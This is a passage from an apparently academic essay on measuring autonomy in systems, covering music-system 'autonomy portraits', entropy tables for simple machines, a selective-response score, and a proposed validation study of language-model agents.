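Bown and Martin recommend taking several measurements rather than one, and sketch how software could do this automatically. A probe program would play inputs to a music system, starting with very monotonous ones and moving to varied ones. For each input, it would plot the joint entropy of input and output against the transfer entropy from input to output. The points would form a curve, the system's autonomy *portrait*.

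Bown and Martin describe three curves they would expect. In an ordinary instrument, input strongly influences output, but only when the input varies. In a random note generator, input never influences output. A musical agent adds variety of its own even when the input is dull, and the input influences it moderately. Bown and Martin measured no systems to check these predictions. They thought that measuring autonomy in music was not yet feasible, because nobody knew which musical features and timescales to record.

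The five machines show roughly how the portrait would work. The table's figures come from one long run of each machine, with its last cell as the output, and count the influence of the last two inputs. The table includes a faulty copier that replaces the input with its own coin toss half the time.

| Machine | Joint entropy, input always 0 | Joint entropy, coin-toss input | Transfer entropy, input always 0 | Transfer entropy, coin-toss input |
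|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier, parity machine, delay line | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock, recording coin | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty copier | 0.81 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 |

The first group looks like an instrument and the second like a random generator. The faulty copier fits the description of a musical agent, because it adds variety when the input is dull and otherwise responds only partly to the input.

Bown and Martin suggest further experiments that would expose the faulty copier. If the probe can reset the system and control its random numbers, it can play the same input twice from different internal states. With the random numbers fixed, the copier responds identically both times, while a system whose responses depend on how far it has got in a piece would respond differently.

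This is a good argument for a profile, since the extra measurement corrects a mistake that would have come from using only the first two. A profile does not rank systems, and users will be tempted to average its scores. Presgraves, who also prefers the profile, points out that averaging makes sense only if the gaps between levels are equal and every dimension matters equally, and nobody has established either.

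### What a valid score should predict

Psychometricians also expect a score to predict later outcomes, a property they call *predictive validity*. A measure of operational autonomy should predict how often an agent will act without permission next month, and one of constitutive autonomy should predict what happens when outside maintenance stops.

For behavioural autonomy, an obvious candidate is persistence, or whether the agent keeps to its course after something changes. But the clock persists perfectly, and so does a faulty program that ignores its operator's new instructions. A better outcome counts both kinds of response:

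$$\text{selective response} = P(\text{changes course}\,|\,\text{relevant change}) - P(\text{changes course}\,|\,\text{irrelevant change}).$$

An agent that changes its plan after 90% of relevant changes and 10% of irrelevant ones gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The clock gets 0 − 0 = 0, and an agent that follows every change, like the copier, gets 1 − 1 = 0. Someone has to decide which changes are relevant, and for an agent with an assigned task this means relevant to the task. Skill at the task therefore also affects the score, so a study would have to control for it. Lassiter and Bent describe a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that could supply some of the tests. It grades how well a system keeps its goal despite distractions and attempts to redirect it.

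A general but not exhaustive search of the literature found no study that checked whether an autonomy score predicts an agent's later conduct in this sense. The closest is Ingel and colleagues' test of trained agents on altered symbol sequences, but it measured task success, so it can't separate autonomy from skill.

### A validation study

Researchers could run such a study with existing language-model agents. The rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a suitable standard. A study should define the property it measures precisely, distinguish it from similar ones and test other explanations, such as memorisation or compliance with instructions.

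The experimenters would build one agent with five switches:

- *Approval*: the agent needs permission for each action, or for none.
- *Plan*: the agent makes and revises its own plan, or follows a script.
- *Randomness*: the sampling temperature is low or high.
- *Idle memory*: the agent does or does not carry a log of old inputs that it never uses.
- *Skill*: the underlying model is weak or strong.

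The first two switches change what might reasonably count as autonomy, and the other three are controls. Combining the five switches gives 32 groups. If each group attempts 20 tasks five times, the study needs 3,200 runs. The study would compute every measure from the same runs and treat runs of the same task as related observations.

A panel would also read the logs without knowing the groups or the scores, and rate self-direction and independence from operators separately. *Measurement Without Validity* proposes a minimum agreement between raters of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, for any score used to decide whether a system may be deployed.

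Afterwards, the agents would do new tasks on unfamiliar websites, with relevant and irrelevant changes partway through. The experimenters would first predict how selectively each agent responds to these changes from its earlier success rate and the entropy of its output. They would then add an autonomy score and check whether the predictions improve for agents left out of the first calculation. If they don't, the score adds nothing useful to the two simpler measures.

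| Measure | What should change it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic degree of autonomy, β | Approval | Skill changes it more than approval does |
| $A_m$, draws unknown | Plan | A higher temperature raises it |
| $A_m$, draws known | Plan | The idle log raises it as much as planning does |
| Effective empowerment | Approval, if refusals limit the agent's effects | More random actions raise it while their effects stay the same |
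| Levels assigned by raters | Approval or plan, depending on the scale | Raters disagree, or a stronger model gets a higher level under the same rules |

Φ and the six-point test need to be tested on other subjects. To test Φ, experimenters could disable hidden units in matched pairs of Albantakis's agents. Φ would fail if a count of the units joined in loops predicted the loss of performance as well as Φ did.

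To test a measure of constitutive autonomy, researchers could compare normal bacteria with bacteria treated with an antibiotic that blocks protein production. The treated cells can keep swimming for a while, so a valid measure should fall well before their behaviour changes. If it fell only when they stopped swimming, it would be measuring behaviour rather than constitutive autonomy.

The choice of switches is also open to challenge. Someone who thinks that only a self-maintaining system can have goals of its own would say that an agent that plans its own route to someone else's goal is no more autonomous than one that follows a script. They would therefore expect no measure to respond to the plan switch.
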